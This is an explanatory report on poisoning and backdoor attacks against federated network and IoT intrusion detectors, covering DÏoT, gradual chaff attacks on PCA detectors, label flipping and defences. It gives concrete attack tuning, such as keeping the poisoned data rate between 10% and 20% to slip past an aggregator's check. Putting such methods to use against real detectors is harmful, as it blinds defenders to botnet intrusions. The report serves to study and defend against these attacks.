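# Backdoor and targeted poisoning of federated IoT and network intrusion detectors

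## What is a federated intrusion detector, and what does poisoning it mean?

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks hostile, such as a scan for vulnerable machines or a flood of packets meant to knock a server offline. Some systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from known intrusions. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* (Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues, 2021) points out that signature systems cannot catch new intrusions. This weakness is one reason researchers have turned to machine learning.

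Learned detectors come in two main forms. An anomaly detector trains on traffic that its owner presumes to be normal, then flags traffic that departs too far from what it learned. It needs no labels or examples of intrusions, but it treats anything in the training traffic as normal, whether or not it should. A classifier trains on flows, which are summaries of the packets two endpoints exchanged, each labelled "benign" or with the name of an intrusion. Mármol Campos and colleagues built a classifier that sorts flows into types such as denial of service, scanning and password attacks. An attacker who wants to corrupt an anomaly detector has to get hostile traffic into the training data. With a classifier, the attack also depends on how the training data is labelled.

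### Why owners of traffic train together

Both forms need a lot of data, and the people who have it are reluctant to share it. Someone who sees the traffic of a household's Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as cameras, smart plugs and sensors, may be able to infer the residents' daily habits. Companies also have reasons not to hand their traffic to third parties. Mármol Campos and colleagues add that pooling data in a distant data centre delays detection, and that constant uploads burden the low-bandwidth wireless links that many IoT devices depend on.

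Training a detector on only one participant's data isn't attractive either. A smart plug sends so little traffic that a single home would need a long time to collect enough. Organisations have more traffic but seldom have the extensive, labelled datasets that deep learning needs (Busnel and Lavaur, *Federated Learning and Network Security*).

Federated learning is a way around this. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The participants, called clients, keep their data and train a shared model locally. They send only the resulting model updates to a server, called the aggregator, which combines them. In intrusion detection, a client is typically a home gateway (the router that connects a household's devices to the internet) or an organisation's site. The IoT devices behind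 a gateway produce the traffic it trains on, but they are not clients themselves.

Busnel and Lavaur distinguish federations of very many small, unreliable devices ("cross-device") from federations of a few institutions with large datasets ("cross-silo"). The difference matters for security because, under plain averaging, one corrupted client has a negligible effect among ten thousand gateways but makes up a fifth of a federation of five companies.

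### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round runs as follows.

1. The aggregator selects the clients that will take part, either all of them or a random subset.
2. It sends them the current global model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own traffic, usually for several passes over the data.
4. Each client sends back its update, meaning the change that local training made to the model's parameters. (In many papers the clients send the whole retrained model. The aggregator knows the starting point, so this comes to the same thing.)
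5. The aggregator combines the updates into a new global model, from which the next round begins.

The standard rule for the last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If k clients return models with parameters w₁ to wₖ, having trained on n₁ to nₖ examples, and n is the total number of examples, the new global model is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / n

For example, a single parameter has a current value of 0.50, and three clients train it. Client A has 6,000 examples and returns 0.52, client B has 3,000 and returns 0.48, and client C has 1,000 and returns 0.90. Weighting each returned value by the client's share of the data gives a new value of 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.546. Client C pulls the parameter up only a little because it holds just a tenth of the data.

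That protection depends on C reporting its size honestly. If C claims 9,000 examples, it gets half the total weight and the average rises to about 0.703. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a paper on defences, raises this problem and gives every client equal weight instead, as many papers on backdoors do. A false count then has no effect, but the average in the example is 0.633, higher than the weighted average with honest counts, because the smallest client now counts as much as the largest. Neither method is safe against a client that returns a harmful value, and a family of alternative rules called robust aggregation tries to limit what such a client can do.

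The aggregator never sees any traffic. This is the purpose of the design, but *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also identifies it as the source of the vulnerability, because nobody can inspect the data behind an update. The aggregator cannot simply distrust unusual updates either, because honest clients hold uneven data (called non-IID in the literature, for "not independent and identically distributed"). One network may have suffered several kinds of intrusion while another has recorded only ordinary use, so their updates will differ even though both clients are honest.

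### DÏoT, a detector for smart homes

Much of the work on poisoning goes back to *DÏoT*, which Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) described as, to their knowledge, the first system to use federated learning for anomaly-based intrusion detection. Its clients are home or small-office security gateways, and its aggregator is an "IoT Security Service" that a large technology company might run. The gateway identifies each device's type and fetches the model for that type, so a camera and a smart plug get different models. In the experiments, 33 consumer devices fell into 23 types.

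Each model works rather like a text predictor. The gateway reduces every packet to a symbol based on seven characteristics: its direction, local port type, remote port type, length, TCP flags (markers that manage a connection), protocols and the time since the previous packet. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information about earlier items, then estimates the probability of each symbol given the 20 before it. A packet with a probability below 0.01 counts as anomalous. Because benign traffic also contains occasional anomalous packets, the gateway raises an alarm only if they make up more than half of a 250-packet window.

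The intrusions in the tests came from Mirai, malware that spreads among poorly secured IoT devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that Mirai peaked at 600,000 infections and launched massive denial-of-service floods in late 2016. Its descendants are still active. In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department announced action against four botnets with more than three million infected devices (*Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, 2026), and The Hacker News reported that all four were Mirai variants (*Global DDoS Attacks*, 2026).

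Nguyen and colleagues infected five devices with Mirai and reported a detection rate of 95.6%, with an average delay of about 257 milliseconds. They also reported no false alarms during a week in which 14 devices ran in real homes. These figures are old, but later papers build on them.

The detection rate is the share of 250-packet windows that DÏoT flagged, and it varied widely with what the malware was doing. DÏoT flagged every window during scanning, 93.45% during infection and 88.96% during floods. The missed flood windows barely delay an alarm, because a flood of about 1,400 packets a second fills more than five windows every second, so DÏoT still raises one almost immediately. When an infected device was only waiting for commands, DÏoT flagged a third of its windows and took over an hour on average to detect it.

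The 95.6% rate also came from a model trained with all of its data in one place. Dividing the same data among 5, 9 and 15 clients lowered the rate only slightly, to 95.43%, 95.01% and 94.07%, still without false alarms. However, even 15 clients is a small federation, and all of the clients were honest.

Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assumed that devices are clean when they leave the factory, which gives the system a period of legitimate traffic to learn from, and that nobody has compromised the gateway. But the gateways keep retraining the model on whatever traffic they collect. The DÏoT paper acknowledges that an adversary could use this retraining to make the model accept malicious traffic, and some of the same researchers later demonstrated this.

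### What the attacker controls

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. In evasion, by contrast, an attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises the intrusion. The harm a poisoner can do depends largely on where in the system they have access, and a federated detector has three such places to consider.

An attacker has the least power when they control only an IoT device behind an honest gateway. They can make the device send any packets they like, and the gateway may record those packets as training data. They can't delete the household's other traffic, edit a label or alter the training program. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues examine this position in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*. They argue that it is more realistic than a compromised gateway, since gateways are strictly secured and many IoT devices are not. An attacker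 could even buy a device and connect it. The position suits an attack on an anomaly detector, where there are no labels to change. It is less useful against a classifier, unless the attacker can also cause the labeling process to assign the wrong labels.

An attacker who controls a client's data can add, remove or alter training records and change their labels, while the client's training program still runs as designed. A dishonest employee at a participating company might have this much access. This case and the case of the infected device are both data poisoning.

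In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's training software, so they can do all of that and also decide how training happens. They can run extra passes, change the training objective, and scale the update up to give it more force or down to make it less conspicuous. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that data poisoning applies to every kind of machine learning, whereas model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning, because clients send model updates directly to the server.

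In all three positions, the aggregator is honest and the attacker cannot compromise it. Papers usually also assume that the attacker has a foothold at fewer than half of the clients. In *FLAME*, Nguyen and colleagues further assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the aggregator's defences, which is sensible for testing a defence but is more than the average botnet operator would know.

### What the attacker wants

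Untargeted poisoning makes a detector worse in general. It may miss intrusions of all sorts, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. Either way, someone is likely to notice. The *FLAME* paper sets this case aside, arguing that an aggregator can defeat it by checking the performance of the models it receives. That seems a little optimistic for intrusion detection because, as Busnel and Lavaur note, a representative test set is hard to build when clients' data are uneven and private.

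Targeted poisoning aims to cause specific errors while leaving the model's other behaviour unchanged. For an intrusion detector, the most important error is a miss, in which the model accepts a particular intrusion as benign. An attacker can try to cause misses by changing labels, for example by marking every port scan in a site's training data as benign so that the model learns to accept port scans in general. In *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) found that the effects of changing labels ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the training settings and the dataset.

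A trigger is more selective. The attacker adds a pattern, such as an unusual packet length, to some of the malicious training examples and labels only those examples as benign. If the attack succeeds, the model still detects ordinary scans but accepts those with the pattern. The attacker must therefore include the pattern in both the training data and the real intrusion. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

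Sources use the word "backdoor" differently. NIST reserves it for attacks with an added pattern. The papers on DÏoT and *FLAME* use it for targeted poisoning more broadly, so a detector that has learned to accept Mirai's unmodified traffic has a backdoor. The broader usage is more practical here, so in this report a backdoor is any planted behaviour that makes the model accept inputs the attacker chooses as benign. A trigger is one way to activate it.

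### How researchers measure success

Four quantities recur in the experiments, and papers do not always define them alike. The most prominent is the attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy:

attack success rate = chosen intrusions accepted as benign / all chosen intrusions tested

The attack success rate is the miss rate on the intrusions that the attacker cares about, and it is rarely zero even without an attack. DÏoT missed about 11% of flood windows with no poisoning, so an attack success rate of 11% on floods would not show that poisoning had any effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing the rate with the same detector's miss rate before the attack.

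The second quantity is meant to show that the poisoned model still works:

main task accuracy = ordinary inputs classified correctly / all ordinary inputs tested

Main task accuracy depends on which traffic counts as "ordinary". In the paper on poisoning DÏoT, Nguyen and colleagues count only benign traffic, so their main task accuracy is the share of benign samples that raise no alarm. A detector that is switched off accepts all benign traffic and every intrusion, so it scores 100% on both main task accuracy and attack success rate, the same as a perfect backdoor. Telling the two apart also requires the detection rate on intrusions that the attacker did not choose.

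The poisoned data rate describes how much malicious data a compromised client trains on, and papers define it in two ways. The paper on poisoning DÏoT divides the amount of malicious data by the amount of benign data. *FLAME*, by an overlapping group of researchers, divides it by the total amount of the client's training data, as do Lin and colleagues.

rate relative to benign data: r = malicious / benign

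rate relative to all data: q = malicious / (benign + malicious) = r / (1 + r)

Suppose a gateway holds 3,000 benign packets and an infected device adds 600 malicious ones. The first definition divides by the benign packets, so the rate is 600 / 3,000, or 20%. The second divides by all packets, so the rate is 600 / 3,600, or 16.7%. The gap widens as the proportion of malicious data grows, and equal amounts of benign and malicious data give 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second. Anyone comparing a threshold from one paper with an attack from another has to convert both rates to the same definition first.

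Last comes the compromised share, which several papers call the poisoned model rate:

compromised share = clients that send poisoned updates / all clients

Papers all calculate the compromised share the same way, but they differ in which clients they count as compromised. In the DÏoT attack, these are honest gateways with an infected device behind them; in *FLAME*, they are clients under the attacker's full control. A compromised share of 20% therefore means a much more powerful adversary in *FLAME* than in the DÏoT attack.

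The share of compromised clients doesn't directly measure their influence either. Under data-weighted FedAvg, client C in the earlier example is one of three clients but has a tenth of the weight. The share can also vary from round to round if the aggregator draws a random subset of clients. If 10 of 100 clients are compromised and the aggregator draws 10 each round, a round includes one compromised client on average, but about a third of rounds include none.

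## How can an infected device teach the detector to accept its traffic?

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from the traffic it receives, so anyone who can send traffic across the monitored network has some influence over what it learns. Training the detector only once, on clean data, would remove that influence, but it would then raise more and more false alarms as households buy new devices and manufacturers update firmware. DÏoT therefore keeps retraining, and each retraining gives an attacker another opportunity. Researchers studied this problem in centralised detectors about ten years before Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated it in a federated one, and the earlier work helps explain why the later attack succeeds.

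### Gradually changing what counts as normal

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, attacked a detector that monitors a whole backbone network, the long-distance links that carry traffic between cities. They tested the attack on Abilene, a US research backbone with 12 sites. The detector measures traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data varies most. Traffic on the links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector subtracts the part of each new measurement that lies along those directions and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

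The attacker in this study wants to flood a victim along a particular route through the network. Before the flood, they send extra traffic of varying volume, called chaff, along the same route. PCA defines "normal" by the directions in which traffic varies most, so the chaff pulls those directions towards that route. Much of the flood then counts as ordinary variation, and the remainder can stay below the alarm threshold. The attacker can add traffic but can't delay or delete anyone else's, and an infected IoT device behind an honest gateway has much the same abilities.

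In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods when trained on clean data. An attacker who could see only the traffic on their own link, and who added chaff when that link was already busy, raised the miss rate to 28% by increasing average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38% with the same increase. In an early version of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), only 4% more traffic doubled the miss rate.

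All of these attacks took place within a single week of training data. A slower version, called Boiling Frog, spreads the poisoning over several weeks. The detector retrains every week after discarding any period it flagged, so a sudden burst of chaff might never reach the training data. The attacker instead starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, and each retrained detector tolerates slightly more than the last. After three weeks, the miss rate reached 50% when traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, and passed 70% when it grew by 15% a week. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff under the slower schedules.

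Nelson compares the 5%-a-week schedule favourably with the one-week attack, which needed about 18% more traffic to reach a 50% miss rate. But 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so the saving is smaller than the difference between 5% and 18%. The attacker mainly gains concealment. The gradual attack ran on simulated traffic because the real Abilene data changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack.

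The researchers' replacement detector, Antidote, uses statistics that a minority of extreme values cannot easily distort. Ordinary PCA measures spread by variance, which a few very large values can inflate without limit. Antidote uses the median distance from the median, so an attacker would need to control about half of the data to move the result arbitrarily far. It also sets its alarm threshold with median-based estimates. Antidote performed almost as well as PCA on clean data and cut the miss rate under poisoning roughly in half. Against a Boiling Frog attack growing at 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while PCA missed more than 50%. Attacks that grew faster became less effective after a few weeks because Antidote rejected more and more of the chaff.

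These tests are good evidence that the choice of statistics matters, but weaker evidence that Antidote is safe, because their most sophisticated chaff was optimised against PCA. Nelson leaves the worst-case attack on Antidote as an open question.

### How much traffic the attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, derived mathematical limits for a much simpler detector. The detector represents each piece of traffic as a point, uses the average of its n training points as a centre, and flags any new point more than a fixed radius from it. Accepted points enter the training data, so the centre moves over time. The attacker knows the detector and all of its training data but can only add points.

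Their best strategy is to place each new point at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the intrusion they want to hide. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves a little, and the next point can go slightly further. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, after i attack points. If the attacker supplies all of the new data, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector remembers everything

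D = i/n, on average, if it keeps only n points and drops old ones at random

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by five radii takes at least 147,000 attack points in the first case and about 5,000 in the second. Forgetting old data lets a detector adapt to a changing network, but it also means an attacker needs far fewer points to poison it.

In practice honest traffic keeps arriving too, and it pulls the centre back. Suppose that a fraction ν of new points comes from the attacker. Each attack point lies one radius ahead of the current centre, while honest points lie, on average, at the original centre, a distance D behind. The push and the pull balance when ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so the expected displacement can never exceed

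D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.11 radii on average, however long they continue. If the intrusion lies further outside the boundary than that, the attack fails.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on 2,950 normal requests to a real web server and 20 types of web exploit. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the formula predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of the hardest exploit, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

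Their longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), adds a second limit. As the centre moves towards the intrusion, some honest traffic on the other side falls outside the accepted region and sets off false alarms. An operator can therefore limit how far the attacker moves the centre by limiting the false alarm rate. This protection depends on the detector having a single centre, which must move away from some of the traffic it already accepts in order to accept new traffic. A neural network may be able to learn to accept malicious traffic while still accepting all the benign traffic.

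### Poisoning through honest gateways

Nguyen and colleagues applied this idea to DÏoT. The attacker controls only IoT devices behind some of the gateways and proceeds as follows.

1. An infected device sends a small amount of malicious traffic among its normal packets.
2. The gateway checks the mixture against the current global model. If there is no alarm, the mixture goes into the training data as normal traffic.
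3. The gateway trains on it exactly as it should and sends its update to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator averages the updates, and the new global model is slightly more tolerant of the malicious traffic.
5. Every gateway receives that model, and the next round starts from it.

Every gateway works as designed throughout the attack. Every home in the federation with that type of device also receives the poisoned model, so the intrusion may go unnoticed in homes the attacker had not accessed before.

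DÏoT separates the device from the client, but some other systems do not. In *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (Famera, Shukla and Bhunia, 2023), each IoT device trains the model itself. An attacker who infects a device could therefore control a client's data and training, which is a much stronger position.

For their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues combined recordings of benign traffic from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The malicious traffic came from five devices infected with Mirai and covered 13 behaviours, including infection, scanning and several kinds of flood. They split the benign recordings into 24 datasets by device type. To simulate a federation, they divided a dataset among 100 clients, giving each about 3,000 packets. In the slides for their conference talk, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based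 Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues give this as roughly two hours of traffic per client.

### Enough poison to learn, too little to notice

The attacker has to send enough malicious traffic for the model to learn to accept it. But if the attacker sends too much, the gateway's own detector may flag the traffic and exclude it from training, or the aggregator, if it inspects updates, may flag the poisoned ones as unusual.

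The researchers measured the limit set by the gateway's detector on 7,688 windows of 250 packets from five device types, including an Amazon Echo and a Netatmo weather station. They added malicious packets to each window until the detector flagged it, which gave a poisoned data rate of 36.7 ± 6.5%. The paper garbles its explanation of this figure, describing it as the amount needed to make the system "incorrectly" identify malware traffic "as malicious", which would be a correct identification. According to the slides, malware traffic went undetected at this rate. The figure probably means that an attacker could add, on average, a little over one malicious packet for every three benign ones before the detector reacted, so some windows must have triggered it at lower rates.

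That limit is stricter than DÏoT's alarm rule might suggest. The rule triggers an alarm only when more than half of a window is anomalous, yet at this limit only about 27% of all packets are malicious. One likely reason is that malicious packets disrupt the sequence the model predicts from, so the benign packets that follow can look anomalous too.

The main experiment used the weather station's data, with no check on updates. Nguyen and colleagues varied the poisoned data rate and the share of gateways with an infected device. The attack success rate was 100% when the poisoned data rate was 35% and 20 of the 100 gateways were affected. When more gateways were affected, a lower poisoned data rate was enough to reach 100%. According to the slides, 20% was enough with 25 affected gateways. The attack success rate stayed below 100% when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected.

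Main task accuracy stayed at 100% in all of these attacks, so an operator who monitors false alarms would see no change. Kloft and Laskov's second limit therefore gives no protection here.

The researchers then added a check at the aggregator, which measures the distance between every pair of client models, uses those distances to sort the models into two groups, and discards the smaller group. Of the 100 clients, 25 were poisoned. At a poisoned data rate of 20%, the poisoned models were about as far from most honest models as honest models were from each other, and the attack reached 100% success after three rounds. At 30%, the poisoned models stood out and the aggregator discarded them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the attacker should choose a rate above 10% and no higher than 20%. In this setup, the aggregator's check limited the attacker more than the gateways' own detector, which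 would usually have let through more poisoned data.

Nguyen and colleagues' check only roughly represents the family of published defences it was meant to stand for. One of those defences, Krum, keeps only the single model closest to its neighbours rather than discarding a group. The artificial clients also all held pieces of the same weather station dataset, so their honest updates were probably more alike than updates from 100 real homes would be. More variety among honest updates could make a poisoned model harder to distinguish, possibly even at 30%. The reported range is evidence that a workable range exists, but the exact figures may not carry over to another federation.

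### A small share of the federation's data

The quantities involved are modest. At a poisoned data rate of 20%, each affected gateway trains on 600 malicious packets. For the whole federation:

malicious packets = 25 × 600 = 15,000

benign packets = 100 × 3,000 = 300,000

malicious relative to benign = 15,000 / 300,000 = 5%

An attack with a 100% success rate therefore needs poison equal to only about 5% of the federation's benign data. The poison also gives the affected gateways slightly more influence, because DÏoT weights each gateway's model by how much data the gateway has, including malicious packets. Each of the 25 gateways now has 3,600 packets, so together they hold 90,000 of the 315,000 packets and get about 28.6% of the weight instead of 25%.

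DÏoT's design suggests why so little poison is enough. A weather station's normal traffic probably contains very few sequences that resemble a Mirai scan, so the model learns little from benign data about what should follow one. The poison can largely determine those predictions, and it only has to raise the predicted probabilities above DÏoT's 1% threshold. Averaging dilutes the poison, since three-quarters of the gateways return models that have never trained on malicious traffic. This would explain why the attack takes several rounds and weakens when very few gateways are affected.

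The similarity between the 5% here and Kloft and Laskov's 5.5% to 15.2% may be a coincidence, because the two detectors work very differently. Kloft and Laskov's formula describes how far a single centre can move, and a neural network has no such centre.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a single success rate for all malicious traffic, without breaking it down by Mirai's 13 behaviours. They don't say whether they used the same recordings for poisoning and testing. If they did, the experiment shows that the model accepts malicious sequences it has already seen, which is easier than accepting new traffic from the same malware. A real flood sends far more packets than a weather station normally does, so an attacker could only add it to the training data in small pieces. DÏoT's features include the time between packets, so a model that has learned to accept those pieces might still flag the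 full flood.

### Clipping and noise

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a defence that limits the influence of every update instead of trying to identify the bad ones. The aggregator scales down any update whose size exceeds a fixed bound (clipping). After averaging, it adds random noise to all the model's parameters to try to mask the effect of the poisoned updates. The researchers set the bound at 2, based on the size of honest updates, and tried noise with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 0.0075.

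Even at the highest noise level, the attack reached 100% success after four rounds when the poisoned data rate was at least 20%. (The slides give the threshold as 15%.) Clipping works best against an attacker who enlarges their update to outweigh everyone else's. Here an honest gateway produces the update by ordinary training, so clipping probably removes little of it.

The defence reduced the detector's main task accuracy to 94.2% at the highest noise level, which means the model wrongly flagged 5.8% of benign samples. The paper isn't clear about whether a "sample" is a 250-packet window or a single packet, and the practical effect depends on which it is. If it is a window, a device that sends 3,000 packets in two hours would cause about eight false alarms a day, whereas DÏoT's original test had none in a week. If it is a single packet, 5.8% is far below the half of a window that must be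 flagged to raise an alarm, and a household might not notice any difference. Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss too large for the defence to be practical. The defence also gave no protection at the higher poisoning rates.

### What the attacker has to know

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detection system's workings and all its parameters but controls none of it. This assumption is standard in security research, and Kloft and Laskov defend it with Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They add that an attacker can approximate an anomaly detector's model by observing the same traffic it trains on. That seems plausible for a smart home, because anyone can buy the same weather station and record what it sends.

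Other knowledge is harder to get. To stay within the range that passes the aggregator's check, the attacker has to know roughly how much honest updates differ from each other, but someone who controls only IoT devices never sees those updates. The attacker would also need to know what share of the gateways they have reached. In the backbone experiments, full knowledge of the network raised the miss rate from 28% to 38% for the same amount of chaff. Nguyen and colleagues made no such comparison. Their results show what a well-informed attacker can do, and one who had to guess might choose a rate that is too low to work or high enough for the aggregator to filter out.

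The attacker also has to get a compromised device into each home before the detector has learned to tolerate it. Judging by DÏoT's original tests, infecting a device behind a working gateway would usually raise an alarm. The attacker could avoid this by infecting devices before their owners connect them or before the gateway is installed. The attacker could also connect their own devices, but doing so on a quarter of the networks in a large federation would take considerable effort. However, the relevant federation includes only homes with the same type of device, so a flaw in one popular camera could give an attacker a large share of that camera's federation while leaving most other homes unaffected.

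Nguyen and colleagues propose stopping the poisoning earlier, at the gateway, which has access to the traffic itself, unlike the aggregator. The gateway could use a more sensitive detector to catch small injections, or train in a way that tolerates some bad data. They cite Antidote as an example of a method that might help, but did not test it. Its median-based statistics would need considerable adaptation to work with a neural network that predicts packets.

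## What happens when a site labels intrusions as benign?

Unlike DÏoT, a classifier also learns from labels, so an attacker can corrupt it by labelling intrusions such as port scans as benign. Researchers call this label flipping. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) assumes the flipped labels come from an insider, or from a participant whose labelling process an outsider has tampered with. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, the aggregator's rule or the other clients' data.

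A site can also mislabel intrusions by accident. If its labelling tool doesn't recognise a new kind of scan and records it as benign, the aggregator gets much the same update as it would from a malicious site. Busnel, Lavaur and colleagues treat negligent and malicious participants as a single problem in *Apprentissage fédéré cherche modèles de qualité, bonne réputation exigée*.

### Random flipping and relabelling one class

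Suppose a site holds 10,000 labelled flows, of which 8,000 are benign and 2,000 are hostile, including 200 port scans. An attacker who reverses 200 labels at random will mislabel about 160 benign flows as intrusions and about 40 intrusions as benign. Only about four of those 40 will be port scans. The other 196 or so scans keep their correct labels, so correctly labelled scans far outnumber mislabelled ones even in the site's own data.

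If the attacker instead relabels all 200 scans as benign, the number of changed labels is the same, but no correctly labelled scan remains. The site's model learns to classify scans as benign, and the rest of its training data is unchanged. Relabelling a whole class is targeted poisoning, unlike random flipping, which is untargeted.

The two attacks also affect overall accuracy differently. If scans make up 2% of the test traffic, a detector that misses every scan loses at most two percentage points of accuracy. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore miss a completely successful targeted attack.

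### How honest clients contradict the false labels

The attacker's main obstacle is other clients that have also seen port scans and label them correctly, and whose updates push the model in the opposite direction.

In a simplified model, the detector gives each scan a score and converts it to p, the probability that the scan is hostile. A higher score means a higher p, and the detector raises an alarm if p is above 0.5. Under the usual training rule for classifiers, with a step size of 1, a client that labels the scan hostile raises the score by 1 − p, and a client that labels it benign lowers the score by p. At p = 0.5, an honest client with scans in its data sends an update of +0.5, the attacker sends −0.5, and a client with no scans sends 0.

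The pushes change as training proceeds. When p reaches 0.9, each honest client adds only 0.1 while the attacker subtracts 0.9, so nine honest clients exactly balance one attacker. In general, if h honest clients and m attackers hold scans, p settles at

p = h / (h + m)

The table applies this to a federation of ten equally weighted clients, one of which is the attacker.

| Honest clients that hold scans | Average update at p = 0.5 | Where p settles |
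| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | +0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | +0.05 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

The compromised share of clients is 10% in every row, but the outcome ranges from a confident alarm to no alarm. In this model, the outcome depends on the attacker's share of the clients that hold the chosen class. It is hard for an attacker to hide an intrusion by relabeling it if every site records it daily, but much easier if only two or three sites have recorded it. Such rarely shared intrusions are common when data is uneven across sites.

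In a real neural network detector, clients without scans still influence how the model classifies scans, because the same parameters handle all traffic. If scans resemble those clients' benign traffic, their honest training may even help the attacker. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack based on the similar idea that flipping labels works better between two classes with similar features.

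Scans also differ from one another, and the ones that look most like benign traffic will probably be the first to slip through. Some damage can therefore occur well before attackers reach half of the clients that hold the class. The survey cites an experiment on images of clothing in which 4% of clients were malicious and recall on the attacked class fell by 10%. (Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model recognises.)

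Clipping is unlikely to help much here either, because label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size (*AntiFLipper*, 2025).

### Tests on network traffic

Léo Lavaur and colleagues in France and Luxembourg have done the most systematic work on label flipping in intrusion detection. In *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) found that the attacks can do significant damage, especially when targeted. In a 2025 journal paper, Lavaur and colleagues found that the damage varied widely with the dataset and with training settings such as the learning rate, and that the attacks are hard to mitigate when clients' data differ.

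The simplified model may explain why both factors matter. The dataset and its division among clients determine how many honest clients hold the chosen class and how closely that class resembles benign traffic. The training settings determine how far each client's model shifts towards that client's labels before the aggregator averages the models. A client that makes many passes over false labels may return a model that has shifted far towards those labels.

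The miss rates below, from Busnel and colleagues, are specifically for the class that the attackers relabelled. Their paper presents a defence called RADAR, but it also tests plain FedAvg with no defence. The detector is a neural network with two hidden layers, and the data comes from four public collections of labelled flows: CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Bot-IoT, ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15. Each collection represents a different kind of organisation, and several clients share it. The researchers trained one FedAvg model for the whole federation, then a separate one for each group of clients with the same dataset.

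| Attackers | Miss rate, one model for all | Miss rate, one model per dataset | Average accuracy, one model per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.10% | 0.09% | 99.24% |
| One | 6.73% | 0.45% | 99.22% |
| Colluding minority | 9.99% | 53.40% | 98.33% |
| Colluding majority | 17.65% | 59.36% | 98.22% |

With one model per dataset, a lone attacker had almost no effect, but a colluding minority made the detector miss more than half of the chosen intrusions. In one minority scenario that the paper plots, the poisoned group had two attackers and three honest clients. In the simplified model, p would be 0.6 there, which is still enough for an alarm, so the real detector seems to fail at a smaller share of attackers than that model predicts.

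Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in that case, partly because the average covers the whole federation, including groups that the attackers couldn't reach. An operator who watched only this number would have little reason to worry.

The single model for all clients had much lower miss rates under collusion, probably because the attackers were a smaller share of the whole federation. But its average accuracy was 77% to 79%, and it missed 5.10% of the chosen class even without an attack. Grouping similar organisations produced a far better detector but left each group with fewer honest clients to outweigh the attackers.

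Busnel and colleagues also tested untargeted flipping, which spreads the false labels evenly over the classes. With one model per dataset, a colluding minority caused an error rate of 6.26%, and a colluding majority caused 94.36%. These are overall error rates rather than miss rates on one class, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table. Still, the gap between 6.26% and 53.40% fits Lavaur and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks do more damage.

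### A forest that outvotes the attacker

Muallem and colleagues tested a detector that combines decision trees instead of averaging parameters. Each of three clients trains a random forest of 100 decision trees, and each tree classifies a flow as benign or hostile. The aggregator pools all 300 trees and classifies each flow by majority vote.

The data came from CICIDS2017, a public collection with 15 traffic categories. The researchers sent 60% of each intrusion type to one client and shared out the remaining 40%. One client then reversed 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of its labels at random. The combined forest's accuracy started at 99.96% and never fell by more than 0.02 percentage points.

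Majority voting explains this result. If all 100 poisoned trees classify an intrusion as benign, at least 51 of the 200 honest trees must make the same mistake to reach the 151 votes needed for a majority. That would rarely happen, because the honest clients' forests were each more than 99.8% accurate on their own test data. With averaging, a harmful value always moves the result a little. Muallem and colleagues expect FedAvg to lose more accuracy but leave that test to future work.

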